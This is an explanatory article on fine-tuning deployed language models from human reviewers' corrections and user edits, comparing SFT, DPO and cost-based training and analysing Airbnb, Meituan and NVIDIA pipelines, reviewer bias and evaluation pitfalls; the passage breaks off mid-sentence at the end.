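# Fine-tuning a deployed language model on human-reviewed outputs: gains, forgetting and reviewer bias

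## From reviewed outputs to a new model version

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities of what could come next. Those probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of texts to adapt it to a particular job. An organisation that already runs a model can get those texts by having people review the model's outputs and correct the mistakes. The corrected outputs then become training data for the next version.

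Researchers were already fine-tuning language models on human preferences in 2019, but the method became standard through work that OpenAI published in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI, with the help of 40 contractors, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions. The contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and used reinforcement learning to push the first model towards answers that scored well. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this was the widely accepted recipe around the time ChatGPT came out, though today's recipes have more stages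 and far more data. Ouyang and colleagues noted that OpenAI could repeat the ranking and reinforcement learning steps on each new version. They also noted that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than to human values in general.

### One turn of the cycle

An online shop might use a language model to draft replies to refund requests. Support staff read each draft and send it, edit it or discard it. Suppose a customer writes that a £30 kettle arrived cracked, and the model drafts the reply "You can return the kettle for a full refund." The shop doesn't want broken goods back if they cost less than £50, so a staff member changes the reply to "You can keep the kettle and get a full refund" and sends that.

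The shop's model is already deployed, so cases like this arise in normal use, and the shop has to log them in detail. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) lists what NVIDIA's internal assistant for employees stores for every response: the question and any rephrasing of it, the answer, the prompts, the search results, the reasoning trace, the safety checks and the time each component took. For every rating, it stores a thumbs up or down and any reason the user gave. This detail helps trace the cause of a wrong answer. For example, if the shop's search step had fetched the refund policy for furniture, the error in the kettle draft would have little to do with the model's weights.

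Next, someone has to select cases for review. In the shop, staff read every draft anyway, but many systems answer customers directly, and nobody can check every answer. Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute. Shukla and colleagues warn that few users rate answers at all, that those who do are more likely to be unhappy, and that a bare thumbs-down seldom explains what went wrong. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe how the Chinese delivery company Meituan selects customer-service conversations for review. A screening model gives each conversation a suspicion score. The system then fills the available review slots with the most suspicious conversations, some that fall near the cut-off, and a sample of low-scoring or rare ones. Taking only the top scores would entrench whatever the screening model already tends to flag, while a purely random draw would waste expensive reviews.

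The next step is correction, and "human-reviewed" systems differ in how much of it people do. In the Airbnb system described in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), support staff get two suggested replies in random order. They mark which reply is better and by how much, record whether they adopted it and why, rate the documents behind it, and add any document the system missed. Meituan relies much less on people. An external frontier model, meaning one of the strongest general models on the market, inspects the outputs and writes the corrections. People repair faulty components, look at some of the cases the system could not settle, and approve each release.

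Reviewers make mistakes, so the data needs filtering. At Airbnb, a human expert and an LLM judge both compare the staff's annotations with what happened in the conversation and flag conflicts. Further filters drop cases with low review scores or only a weak preference. At this stage, somebody at the shop should catch the ten good drafts that the new hire "corrected" without knowing about the £50 rule.

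Training on what remains produces a candidate model, which still has to pass a test. The shop needs a held-out set of cases that were not used in training. Keeping the two sets separate can be harder than it looks. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that nobody whose prompts were in the training data also appeared in the test data. The shop also needs to check for regressions, which are cases that the old version got right and the candidate gets wrong. Atreja, White and colleagues at Fastino Labs, a company that adapts small models, allow a retrained model at most two new errors on a set of cases that the old one handled correctly (*Pioneer Agent*, 2026).

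Release is the last step, and Jiang and colleagues write it as a formula. If $\theta_k$ stands for the weights now in service and $\theta'_k$ for the candidate's, then

$$\theta_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \theta'_k & \text{if the candidate passes the gate} \\ \theta_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Before release at Meituan, a new version must score at least as well offline as the deployed version, compare satisfactorily in live use with the outside model that the company wants to replace, and receive a person's approval. Shukla and colleagues add the precaution of releasing the new version to a small group of users first, with a way to roll it back. The new version then drafts replies and staff correct them, which helps produce the data for training the next version.

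### What goes into the record

A logged case has five parts, $(x, y, y^+, v, r)$:

| Part | Symbol | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $x$ | The customer's message, the order record and the refund policy |
| Model output | $y$ | "You can return the kettle for a full refund." |
| Corrected output | $y^+$ | "You can keep the kettle and get a full refund." |
| Verdict | $v$ | Wrong |
| Reason | $r$ | "Broken on arrival and under £50, so no return needed" |

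Review records are often incomplete. A thumbs-down with no comment supplies only $v$, and neither of the training losses below can use it until somebody writes a correction. Even a complete record can be ambiguous, since an edit may correct a fact or only reflect the reviewer's taste.

Jiang and colleagues keep the exact request the model received when it made the error, and they do not let a correction draw on anything learned later. Suppose the member of staff had phoned the courier and learned that the kettle fell off a trolley. A corrected reply that mentions the trolley would be true, but nothing in $x$ supports it, so training on it would teach the model to make up such details. They also store each case with the policy in force at the time. If the shop lowers its limit to £20 next year, the kettle correction will still be right for its $x$, which contains the old policy.

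### Two ways to train on a correction

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the corrected reply more probable. A loss is a number that training tries to push down, and for a single case Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, give the standard one, here in the notation of the table:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^+|} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}\right)$$

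Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $|y^+|$ for the number of tokens in the corrected reply, $y^+_t$ for the $t$-th token, and $y^+_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The term $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y^+_t$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Training sums this expression over all the cases.

In the kettle case, treat each word as one token, and suppose that after "You can" the old model gives "keep" a probability of only 0.05 because it strongly favours "return". (The numbers are invented.) "Keep" then adds $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$ to the loss, while a word the model already expects, such as "kettle" at 0.95, adds about 0.05. Nearly all the training signal therefore comes from the word the old model got wrong. If training raises the probability of "keep" to 0.6, its contribution to the loss drops to about 0.5. The formula doesn't include the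 draft, so "return" becomes less likely only because the probabilities at each position must add up to one.

Preference optimisation uses the draft as well. It works on a preference pair, two outputs for one input with one marked as better, and here the correction is the better one. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. For one pair its loss is

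$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{h(y^+)}{h(y)}\right), \qquad h(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and training averages it over all pairs. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a copy of the model from before this round of training, and it stays fixed. The fraction $h$, which the loss uses once for the correction and once for the draft, therefore measures how much more or less probable a whole reply has become since the start. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$, which the trainer chooses, controls how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point.

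The formula assumes that every reply has a hidden score, and that the chance of a reviewer preferring one reply to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores. Rafailov and colleagues show that if a model maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for straying from the reference, then each score equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the fraction, plus a term that depends only on $x$. Subtracting one reply's score from the other's cancels that term, which gives the DPO loss.

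At the start of training on the kettle pair, the model and the reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training then makes the correction twice as probable and the draft half as probable. The loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$ and to 0.22 with $\beta = 1$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference because, after the same shift, moving further would reduce the loss by less. However, the loss depends only on the ratio of the two fractions, so it would be exactly the same if the correction became half as probable and the draft an eighth as probable, even though the model would then be less likely to produce the correction than before training.

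Whichever loss the shop picks, it can use either full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in the model, or low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced. Low-rank adaptation keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$. The shop adds their product to the original matrix ($W_0 + BA$) and can subtract it later.

### Fixing something other than the weights

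Some corrections should be made without training. The shop could state the £50 limit in the prompt, the standing instructions that go in front of every request. It could also fix the policy page in the document store, from which the system copies relevant passages into the input. Either change alters $x$ but not the weights, and takes effect with the next customer.

A rule can also act after the model has finished. Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Gym*, describe a Google Cloud system in which experts turn their corrections into such rules. When a case meets a rule's conditions (the item arrived broken, it cost under £50 and the draft asks for a return), the system changes the output. They prefer this to retraining because a rule works at once and anyone can read, edit or delete it. With LoRA, the shop can remove a whole update but can't easily remove one bad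 correction from the thousands that shaped it. But a rule covers only the cases that meet its conditions. A change in the weights can carry over to a cracked teapot, or to a customer who describes the damage in a way nobody foresaw, though it can also carry over to cases where it does harm.

Jiang and colleagues sort failures by cause before training. Policy owners revise wrong or ambiguous policy text, and engineers repair tools that failed. An error becomes training data only if the model made it with the right instructions and working tools. Suppose the shop's policy page had wrongly required a return for every item, and the draft had followed it. Training on the correction would teach the model to disregard the policy in its input, which the shop would discover the next time it changed its policy.

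### Terms for what can go wrong

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. After training on a few thousand refund replies, the shop's assistant might write excellent refund replies but no longer be able to answer a delivery question in Spanish. A common precaution is replay, which means mixing older examples into the new data.

Researchers disagree about what causes forgetting, and much of the argument concerns on-policy training, which uses outputs sampled from the model being trained. SFT on staff corrections is off-policy because a person wrote the text. During training, the model predicts each word from the staff member's preceding words, but once deployed it must continue from its own. Meituan instead uses a form of self-distillation, which trains the model on its own attempts by comparing them, token by token, with the predictions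 of a copy that has the correction in its input.

Reviewers' mistakes can be random or lean consistently in one direction. When they are random, a tired reviewer might approve a bad draft while another spoils a good one. Suppose that 10 out of 100 corrections in kettle cases wrongly demand a return, with no pattern to them. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, so a well-fitted model would give "keep" a probability of about 0.9. If the shop always used the most likely word, the ten mistakes would not affect the model's output.

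Reviewer bias shifts corrections consistently in one direction. If staff tend to demand returns from customers who write in poor English, the quality of the English is part of $x$, and the model can fit that pattern as readily as it fits the £50 rule. More corrections from the same team would only make the model fit it more closely. Bias can also come from the review set-up, as with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whichever answer came first. Both losses treat $y^+$ as correct, because neither has a term for whether it was right.

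Any organisation that trains a model on its reviewers' corrections needs to find out whether the new version is better at its job, what abilities it has lost, and whose errors it has learned.

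## What a user's edit can teach a model

People usually edit a model's draft because they need the text, and they stop when it is good enough for them. This makes edits easy to collect but hard to interpret. The edited reply may be exactly what the user wanted, only somewhat better than the draft, or the same content in the user's own style.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of training on such edits. Offline, the trainer has a log of cases, each with the input $x$, the model's draft $y$ and the user's version $y^+$, which equals $y$ if the user changed nothing. In each round of the live phase that follows, the model answers a new input, the user edits the answer, and the model receives a penalty equal to the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft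 into the user's version. The goal is to keep the total penalty as low as possible. In the experiments, the distance is divided by the length of the draft. In the refund example, the staff member replaces "return" with "keep" and "for" with "and", and inserts "get". These three changes to a nine-word draft give a penalty of 0.33.

### Three readings of one edit

The trainer can use the edited reply $y^+$ as a target to imitate, applying the SFT loss to it and ignoring the draft. This works if users keep editing until the reply is what they want. If they tend to stop halfway, the model learns to write half-corrected replies.

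An edit can also supply a preference pair, with $y^+$ as the better reply, and Misra and colleagues train on such pairs with the DPO loss. A partial edit is enough here, as long as it improves the draft. Edits of taste are more of a problem, because a staff member who changes "Hi" to "Hello" produces a pair that counts as much in the loss as the one about the kettle.

Or the trainer can look only at how much the user changed. This takes two steps. The trainer first fits a cost model $\hat f$ that predicts the charge $c_i$ in each of the $n$ logged cases:

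$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i, y_i) - c_i\right)^2$$

Reinforcement learning then searches for the weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar f(x,y) + \beta \log h(y)\right]$$

where $h(y)$, as in the DPO loss, is the reply's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference, and $\bar f$ is a pessimistic version of $\hat f$. Among all the cost models that fit the log about equally well, it takes the highest prediction, which discourages the model from drifting towards replies that only look cheap because the log has few like them.

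Scoring a draft by how much the user edits it assumes that people edit bad drafts more than good ones, which isn't always true. The kettle correction fixes a breach of policy by changing three words, while turning a correct reply into bullet points might change thirty. *PREDICT* (2024) gives an example of how poorly edit distance can track what a user wants. GPT-4o summarised an encyclopedia article on hot dogs twice as a haiku and once as a short sentence. By Levenshtein distance, one haiku was closer to the sentence than to the other haiku.

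Lazy users affect the three readings differently. If a tired staff member sends a bad draft unchanged, imitation makes the model more likely to produce that draft again. The preference pair consists of two identical replies, so the DPO loss is 0.69 whatever the weights, and the model learns nothing from the pair. The cost reading gives the draft a penalty of zero, which is the best possible score.

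### What the theory predicts

Misra and colleagues define the ideal model as the one with the lowest expected charge plus a penalty for straying from the reference model. It has the form

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the average charge that reply $y$ would bring. So a reply counts as good in this theory to the extent that users leave it alone, whether or not it is correct.

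They then assume that users turn worse replies into better ones more often than the reverse, in proportion to the ideal model's probabilities. If $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the chance that a user changes $y$ into $y'$, then

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

The log can contain the pair $y$ and $y'$ either because the model wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or because the model wrote $y'$ and the user changed it to $y$. Comparing the probabilities of these two cases shows that $y'$ is the edited version with probability $\sigma\big((c(x,y) - c(x,y'))/\beta\big)$. DPO assumes the same rule, with a high hidden score in place of a low editing cost. This justifies using DPO here even though a person wrote one of the two replies.

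Another assumption is that the user has at least a probability $\gamma$ of turning any draft into the best reply in one edit. One round of editing then closes at least a share $\gamma$ of the gap between the old model's distribution of replies and the ideal one. SFT can at best reproduce the edited replies, so the rest of the gap can remain however many edits the trainer collects. At most a tenth of the original gap remains if $\gamma = 0.9$, but up to nine tenths could remain if $\gamma = 0.1$.

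DPO has no such floor, but it needs more data when the logged pairs poorly cover the replies a trained model might give. Learning from cost also has no floor, provided that the cost function is simple enough to learn and the old model sometimes produced the replies the ideal model would be likely to give. Misra and colleagues analysed this method but did not run it, because it was too hard to implement.

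### Combining the readings

Since imitation and preference learning fail in different circumstances, Misra and colleagues also tried using both. Their "early ensemble" trains one model on the sum of the two losses, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, where the trainer chooses the weight $\lambda$. Their "late ensemble" keeps three trained models (SFT, DPO and the early ensemble) and decides in each live round which of them should answer. After trying each once, it picks the model with the lowest value of

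$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where $C$ is the total charge that the model has run up so far, $N$ is how often it has answered, $t$ is the round and $\alpha$ sets how much to explore. The second term gives rarely used models another chance.

In the tests, the model summarised articles and wrote emails from notes. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) had introduced both tasks. Each type of source document had a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The model saw the document but not its type or the list. Another language model, Qwen3 32B, played the user. A "strong" user edited for every preference on the list, and a "weak" user edited for a random few each time, though the same reply would satisfy both.

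Misra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 logged summaries or 10,000 emails from each kind of user. They ran the 200-round live phase three times, always with the strong user. The table gives the average charge per reply, so lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, strong user's log | Summaries, weak user's log | Emails, strong user's log | Emails, weak user's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
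| No fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicted, SFT reduced the editing that summaries needed by over 40% when trained on the strong user's edits, and by almost nothing when trained on the weak user's. DPO did equally well on emails with either user's edits, which also fits the theory. But on summaries, DPO did better with the weak user's edits, and with the strong user's it did worse than no training. The theory doesn't explain this.

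One possible reason is that smaller edits make cleaner pairs. *DCRM* (2025) proposes that models learn most from preference pairs whose replies differ in many desired ways and few others. Another possible reason is that DPO training was unstable. Both DPO and the early ensemble tended to repeat text until they hit the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to trim the repetitions.

Combining the losses helped a lot on summaries. On emails it did no better than DPO, and with the weak user's log it barely improved on no fine-tuning. The late ensemble had the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best method, but the difference (0.159 versus 0.161) is well within the noise. On emails with the strong user's log, the ensemble was slightly worse than all three of the models it chose among. That can only be chance, which suggests that the smaller differences in the table are unreliable.

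Misra and colleagues then replaced the live user with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, without retraining anything. The ranking stayed much the same, and the early ensemble's edit scores fell to 0.18 and 0.26 on summaries. But the scores for the model without fine-tuning also fell, from about 0.95 to 0.85, so the new user probably edits less. It also had the same hidden preferences as the old one, so the test covers later users who edit differently but not those with different preferences. If later users preferred prose to bullet points, the late ensemble could only choose among three models that had all learned from the bullet-point log.

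In that situation, Gao and colleagues recommend leaving the model's weights unchanged. Their system infers a description of the user's preferences from past edits to similar documents and adds it to the prompt, where the user can read and change it. The system cut editing by 31% on summaries and 73% on emails in tests where GPT-4 was both the writer and the simulated user.

### Airbnb checks its edits first

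Real edits are messier than simulated ones, and Airbnb filters them before training. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an Airbnb system, separate from the company's reply suggestions, that writes short notes during a support conversation. Support staff can correct each note, and the corrected version goes straight into the prompt for the next one. In the paper's example, a staff member shortens a wordy note to "Guest Tom wanted to refund but he cannot find the host". The edit is more concise, but "wanted to refund" should be "wanted a refund", and a model that imitated the edit would learn the error as well as the concision.

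For training, Airbnb logs each note before and after the edit. An LLM checks the edited version for correctness and completeness, and people review a sample. If a note fails, a stronger model rewrites it. The LLM and human reviewers then compare the before and after versions, and only pairs with a clear improvement go into the training data.

Airbnb had already fine-tuned its model, Mixtral 8x7B, on 30,000 other examples. It then trained the model for one round on 8,000 examples from edits, using ORPO, a preference method that also has an imitation term. On 1,200 conversations, the overall score, an average of completeness, truthfulness and conciseness, rose from 0.879 to 0.885. Nearly all of the gain came from completeness, which rose from 0.824 to 0.842. The overall gain is statistically significant (95% interval 0.0028 to 0.0096) but much smaller than the gain from the earlier fine-tuning,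 which raised the score from 0.787 to 0.879. An LLM judge scored completeness and truthfulness, and an LLM had also helped choose the training pairs, so some of the gain could come from the model learning to write responses that LLM judges score highly.

Wu and colleagues also report that the live notes cut the time staff spent on a case by 3%, and by up to 9% on the most complex cases. They compared sites that had live notes with sites that got a summary at the end of the conversation, so the results don't measure how much training on edits contributed.

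Airbnb also did not train a model on unfiltered edits for comparison. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) did so for medical notes in *Actionable Feedback*. They estimate that over 45% of the notes that clinicians edited in a commercial product contain added information that the model's input doesn't support. This is the same problem as with the kettle and the courier's trolley, on a large scale. The estimate is rough because it relies on an LLM tagger, and they checked its hits by hand in only 20 cases.

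Because the real edits could not be published, one study used GPT-5.5 to simulate edits to hospital summaries, drawing on what clinicians had written. Training three small models to imitate the raw edits brought their summaries closer to the clinicians' but made the models invent more. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. Undoing the unsupported edits before training kept much of the gain with little or no loss of accuracy.

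Filtering out edits that reflected personal taste was less clearly useful. It made two of the models somewhat more faithful to their input but also less like the clinicians. The tagger agreed with experts on what counted as personal taste only 52% of the time, so the filter probably removed some useful corrections.

### One error fixed, one left in

Suppose the shop's model drafts "You can return the kettle for a full refund. The money will reach you in 3 days." Refunds take 10 days. The staff member corrects the first sentence, misses the error in the second and sends the reply.

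Under imitation, "3 days" is part of the target, so training makes it more probable. The staff member has unintentionally endorsed the error.

Under the preference reading, both replies contain the wrong sentence. Call it $s$, call the first sentence $a$ before the edit and $a^+$ after it, and write $r$ for the logarithm of a text's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference. DPO then tries to increase

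$$\left[r(a^+ \mid x) - r(a \mid x)\right] + \left[r(s \mid x, a^+) - r(s \mid x, a)\right]$$

If the first sentence has no influence on how probable "3 days" is, the second bracket is zero and the model learns nothing about the refund time from the pair. In practice, the two terms may not cancel exactly. Training can also increase the sum by making "3 days" more likely after the corrected sentence and less likely after the old one. This is a problem because the new model will mostly write the corrected sentence. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) discusses cases in which both replies in a pair lose probability and other replies gain it, and the pair does not control which refund promises those other replies contain.

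If edits are treated as a penalty and staff never edit the refund time, otherwise identical replies that say "3 days" and "10 days" get the same penalty. By the formula for the ideal model, the odds between them then don't change.

The readings differ more if staff sometimes notice the error. Suppose they correct the refund time in 20 of 100 such cases. A well-fitted SFT model would still write "3 days" with a probability of 0.8. For DPO, 20 pairs favour "10 days" and none favour "3 days", so the model can learn the right answer from a minority of careful edits. The cost method gets only a weak signal, because changing one word of an 18-word reply in a fifth of cases gives an average cost of 0.011. With $\beta = 0.1$, that lowers the odds of "3 days" by about a tenth.

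A filter that compares the two versions would let the half-corrected reply through, because it is clearly better than the draft, and the imitation term in ORPO would then reinforce "3 days". Airbnb's earlier check tests whether the edited text is correct, so it could catch the mistake and trigger a rewrite, as long as the checker has the correct refund time.

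## Staff corrections at Airbnb and NVIDIA

A trainer has to guess what people meant by their edits. Airbnb reduces this guesswork by asking its support staff direct questions about the replies a model suggests. It presented this system in 2025 at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, along with the summarisation system that learns from edited notes.

Three models produce each suggestion. A retrieval model picks 75 candidates from about ten thousand documents, such as policies, customer guides and old cases. A ranking model keeps the eight that look most relevant, and a generation model, Mixtral 8x7B, writes the reply from those. Zhao and colleagues found that replies became less helpful when more than eight documents were used. If a reply gets the £50 rule wrong, the retrieval model may have missed the rule, the ranking model may have left it out of the top eight, or the generation model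 may have received it but failed to use it.

### Four questions about each case

In the pilot, 40 support staff served US customers through a messaging channel where replies can take hours. They annotated more than 5,000 cases at about 11 per person per day, or roughly 12 days' work for the group.

Suppose one of them handled the cracked kettle case. They might rate the reply that lets the customer keep the kettle as "significantly better" and record that they sent that reply and why. They might also mark the furniture refund policy as irrelevant and add the page on damaged goods that the system had missed.

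Airbnb uses ORPO to train the generation model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Documents that staff marked as relevant or added themselves become positive examples for the retrieval model. Its negative examples are documents that staff marked as irrelevant, plus some random ones. The ranking model trains on the same labels. Given a message and a document, it learns to output "relevant" or "not relevant", and the probability it gives to "relevant" is the document's score.

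Annotators took a median of between one and two minutes per question, or about an hour a day for 11 cases. Average times were much higher and would come to almost three hours a day. Zhao and colleagues report that the annotators stayed about as productive as colleagues who did not annotate, so the long times probably include periods when a form was open but nobody was working on it. They also warn that staff may tire of the task over a longer period.

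A human expert and an LLM judge then check the annotations for conflicts with the conversation. For example, a staff member might prefer one reply but send the other, or reject a draft for its formatting and then use the same formatting. They might also quote a policy to the customer after marking it as irrelevant, or mention a refund amount without recording where it came from. These checks can catch inconsistent annotations, but not a mistake that is consistent with the conversation, such as when a staff member wrongly believes that the customer must return the kettle, prefers the reply that says so and sends it.

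### Gains over the older method

Before the pilot, Airbnb's annotators reviewed logged and simulated conversations offline, in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool. Updating the models took three months then, but takes weeks with live annotation.

To compare the two methods, Airbnb used the earliest 90% of the live annotations for training and the most recent 10% for testing. The baseline was the existing system, which had already learned from earlier offline annotations.

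| Measure | Baseline | Offline annotation | Live annotation | Gain, baseline to live | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 | 0.074 | 11.7% |
| Precision@8 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.053 | 14.8% |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 | 0.055 | 8.4% |
| Citation correctness | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 | 0.037 | 38.1% |
| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.031 | 3.6% |

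Recall@75 is the share of the relevant documents that the retrieval model gets into its 75 candidates, and precision@8 is the share of the final eight that are relevant. For citations, let $M$ be the set of documents the model cites and $H$ the set that staff cite. The score is

$$\frac{|M \cap H|}{|M \cup H|}$$

If the model cites the refund policy and the delivery page, and staff cite the refund policy and the damaged-goods page, one of the three documents is in both sets and the score is 0.33.

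The paper's headline figures are relative gains, which look largest where the baseline was lowest. Citation correctness improved by 38%, but it rose only slightly from a very low baseline. The 14.8% gain in precision means that about 3.3 of the eight documents were relevant, up from 2.9. The paper also reports the lead of live over offline annotation inconsistently, as a relative gain for precision (4.1%) but as a difference in percentage points for recall (3.8%).

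Much of the improvement didn't need live annotation. Another round of training on offline annotations produced about 70% of the precision gain, 60% of the helpfulness gain and 40% of the citation gain.

In direct comparisons, people preferred the reply from the model trained on live annotations 60% of the time and the baseline's reply 33% of the time, with no preference in the rest. Zhao and colleagues also report that staff adopted 4.5% more of the suggestions, but don't give the two adoption rates, so the 4.5% could be a relative gain or a difference in percentage points.

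### Why live annotation did better

Live annotations fit what happened in the conversation more often than offline ones did. The share that fit, called the agreement rate, was 0.83 live and 0.64 offline for preferences, 0.78 and 0.72 for adoption, and 0.92 and 0.44 for document relevance.

Zhao and colleagues tested timing separately on about 2,000 cases, with staff using the live tool either during the conversation or after it. Timing made almost no difference to preferences, adoption or relevance, so it can't explain why agreement on relevance doubled. The better live tool seems a more likely cause. The offline tool was badly suited to recording missing documents, and some of the offline conversations were simulated.

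Timing did matter for missing documents, where agreement was 76% if staff answered during the conversation and 64% if they answered afterwards. Staff may forget which pages they consulted. The size of the effect is uncertain because these figures average the agreement rates for the LLM judge, which rose from 58% to 76%, and the human expert, which rose only from 70% to 77%. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording missing documents at once and leaving the other questions until after the reply has been sent.

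The timing experiment also casts some doubt on the agreement rates. Staff who annotated during the conversation had an agreement rate of only 67% for preferences, close to the offline figure of 64%, although the same tool and timing had produced 83% in the main comparison. The rate evidently depends a good deal on which cases, staff or checkers are involved.

Zhao and colleagues justify averaging the two verdicts by citing a correlation of over 0.90 between the LLM judge and the human experts. The eight pairs of average scores they publish do correlate at 0.90. The judge and the experts therefore found the same questions harder, but they could still disagree about which individual annotations were wrong.

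The filter may also explain the better results. Before training, an LLM judge removed 14% of the examples for the retrieval and ranking models and 35% of those for the generation model. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training without this step, recall fell from 0.708 to 0.670 and citation correctness from 0.131 to 0.112, while the other scores barely changed.

Without the filter, the scores for recall, precision and citation correctness (0.670, 0.394 and 0.112) are identical to those for offline annotation. All three are unlikely to match by chance, so the table may contain a copying error. If the figures are right, live annotation without the filter was no better than offline annotation on these measures.

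The scores with the filter also differ slightly from the main comparison (precision is 0.402 instead of 0.410, and helpfulness 0.703 instead of 0.713), although the set-up appears to be the same. If the 0.008 difference in precision is ordinary variation between runs, live annotation's 0.016 lead over offline annotation in precision is only about twice that variation.

### Who set the test and who marked it

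The test cases came from the same stream of live annotations as the training data. Splitting them by date stops later cases from leaking into training, but the same staff presumably labelled both parts with the same tool. If they habitually overlook a relevant page, a model loses marks for citing it, which gives an advantage to a model that has learned to overlook it too. The model trained on offline annotations had no chance to learn these habits. An independent test would need labels from other people.

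Models also did part of the scoring. The helpfulness score averages the output of a Mistral 7B model trained on human preferences and GPT-4's answers to seven yes-or-no prompts based on Airbnb's criteria. Each component agreed with the company's experts about 80% of the time. Since the generation model is also trained on human preferences, it could score higher by learning a style that reviewers like, even if its replies were no more useful to customers.

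Model judges can also miss real improvements. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to 500 difficult prompts. Two models then revised each faulty answer, once with simulated user feedback and once without. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 78% with feedback and 43% without.

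A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions. When only the revision written with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred it 81% of the time for Qwen's revisions but only 55% for Gemini Flash's. On feedback from real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. Ties counted as failures, so the judge did not necessarily prefer the uncorrected revision in the remaining cases. The figures for real conversations are less reliable because a model decided which errors were fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators.

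Still, the finding matters for corrections that contain knowledge the judge lacks. A judge with no information about the £50 rule has little basis for preferring the reply that follows it. Airbnb's prompts include some of the company's criteria, but its helpfulness score could still understate gains from such corrections and overstate gains in style.

### What staff prefer and what they send

In another experiment, Airbnb trained the generation model only on clear preferences, where staff had marked one reply as "better" or "significantly better". Helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation correctness fell from 0.123 to 0.109. (These starting scores differ from the baseline in the main comparison, so only the changes are comparable.)

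Airbnb then added an adoption filter, which counted a preference only if staff had also used the draft. Citation correctness rose to 0.137, higher than before training, but helpfulness fell back to 0.718, which erased two thirds of the earlier gain.

Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a better balance but don't explain it. Staff may compare two replies mostly by how they read, and check the sources only when they are about to send one to a customer. If so, a preference alone would be weak evidence of whether the reply rests on the right policy. Some of the drop in helpfulness may also matter little, because the helpfulness score comes partly from a model trained on preferences.

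Airbnb trains its models on a mix of new annotations and annotations from earlier rounds. The generation model's training data was half new and half old, while the ranking model got two new examples for every old one. Mixing in old data, known as replay, is mainly a way to protect old abilities, but compared with training only on new annotations, it raised precision by 4% on recent cases as well as by 8% on older ones.

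The ranking model did best when it trained only on annotations that the checkers agreed with, but the retrieval model did best when the disputed ones stayed in. The retrieval result is surprising because removing 14% of that model's examples with the LLM filter apparently helped it so much. The filter may remove a worse kind of error than an ordinary disagreement between annotator and checker.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the training with four other generation models:

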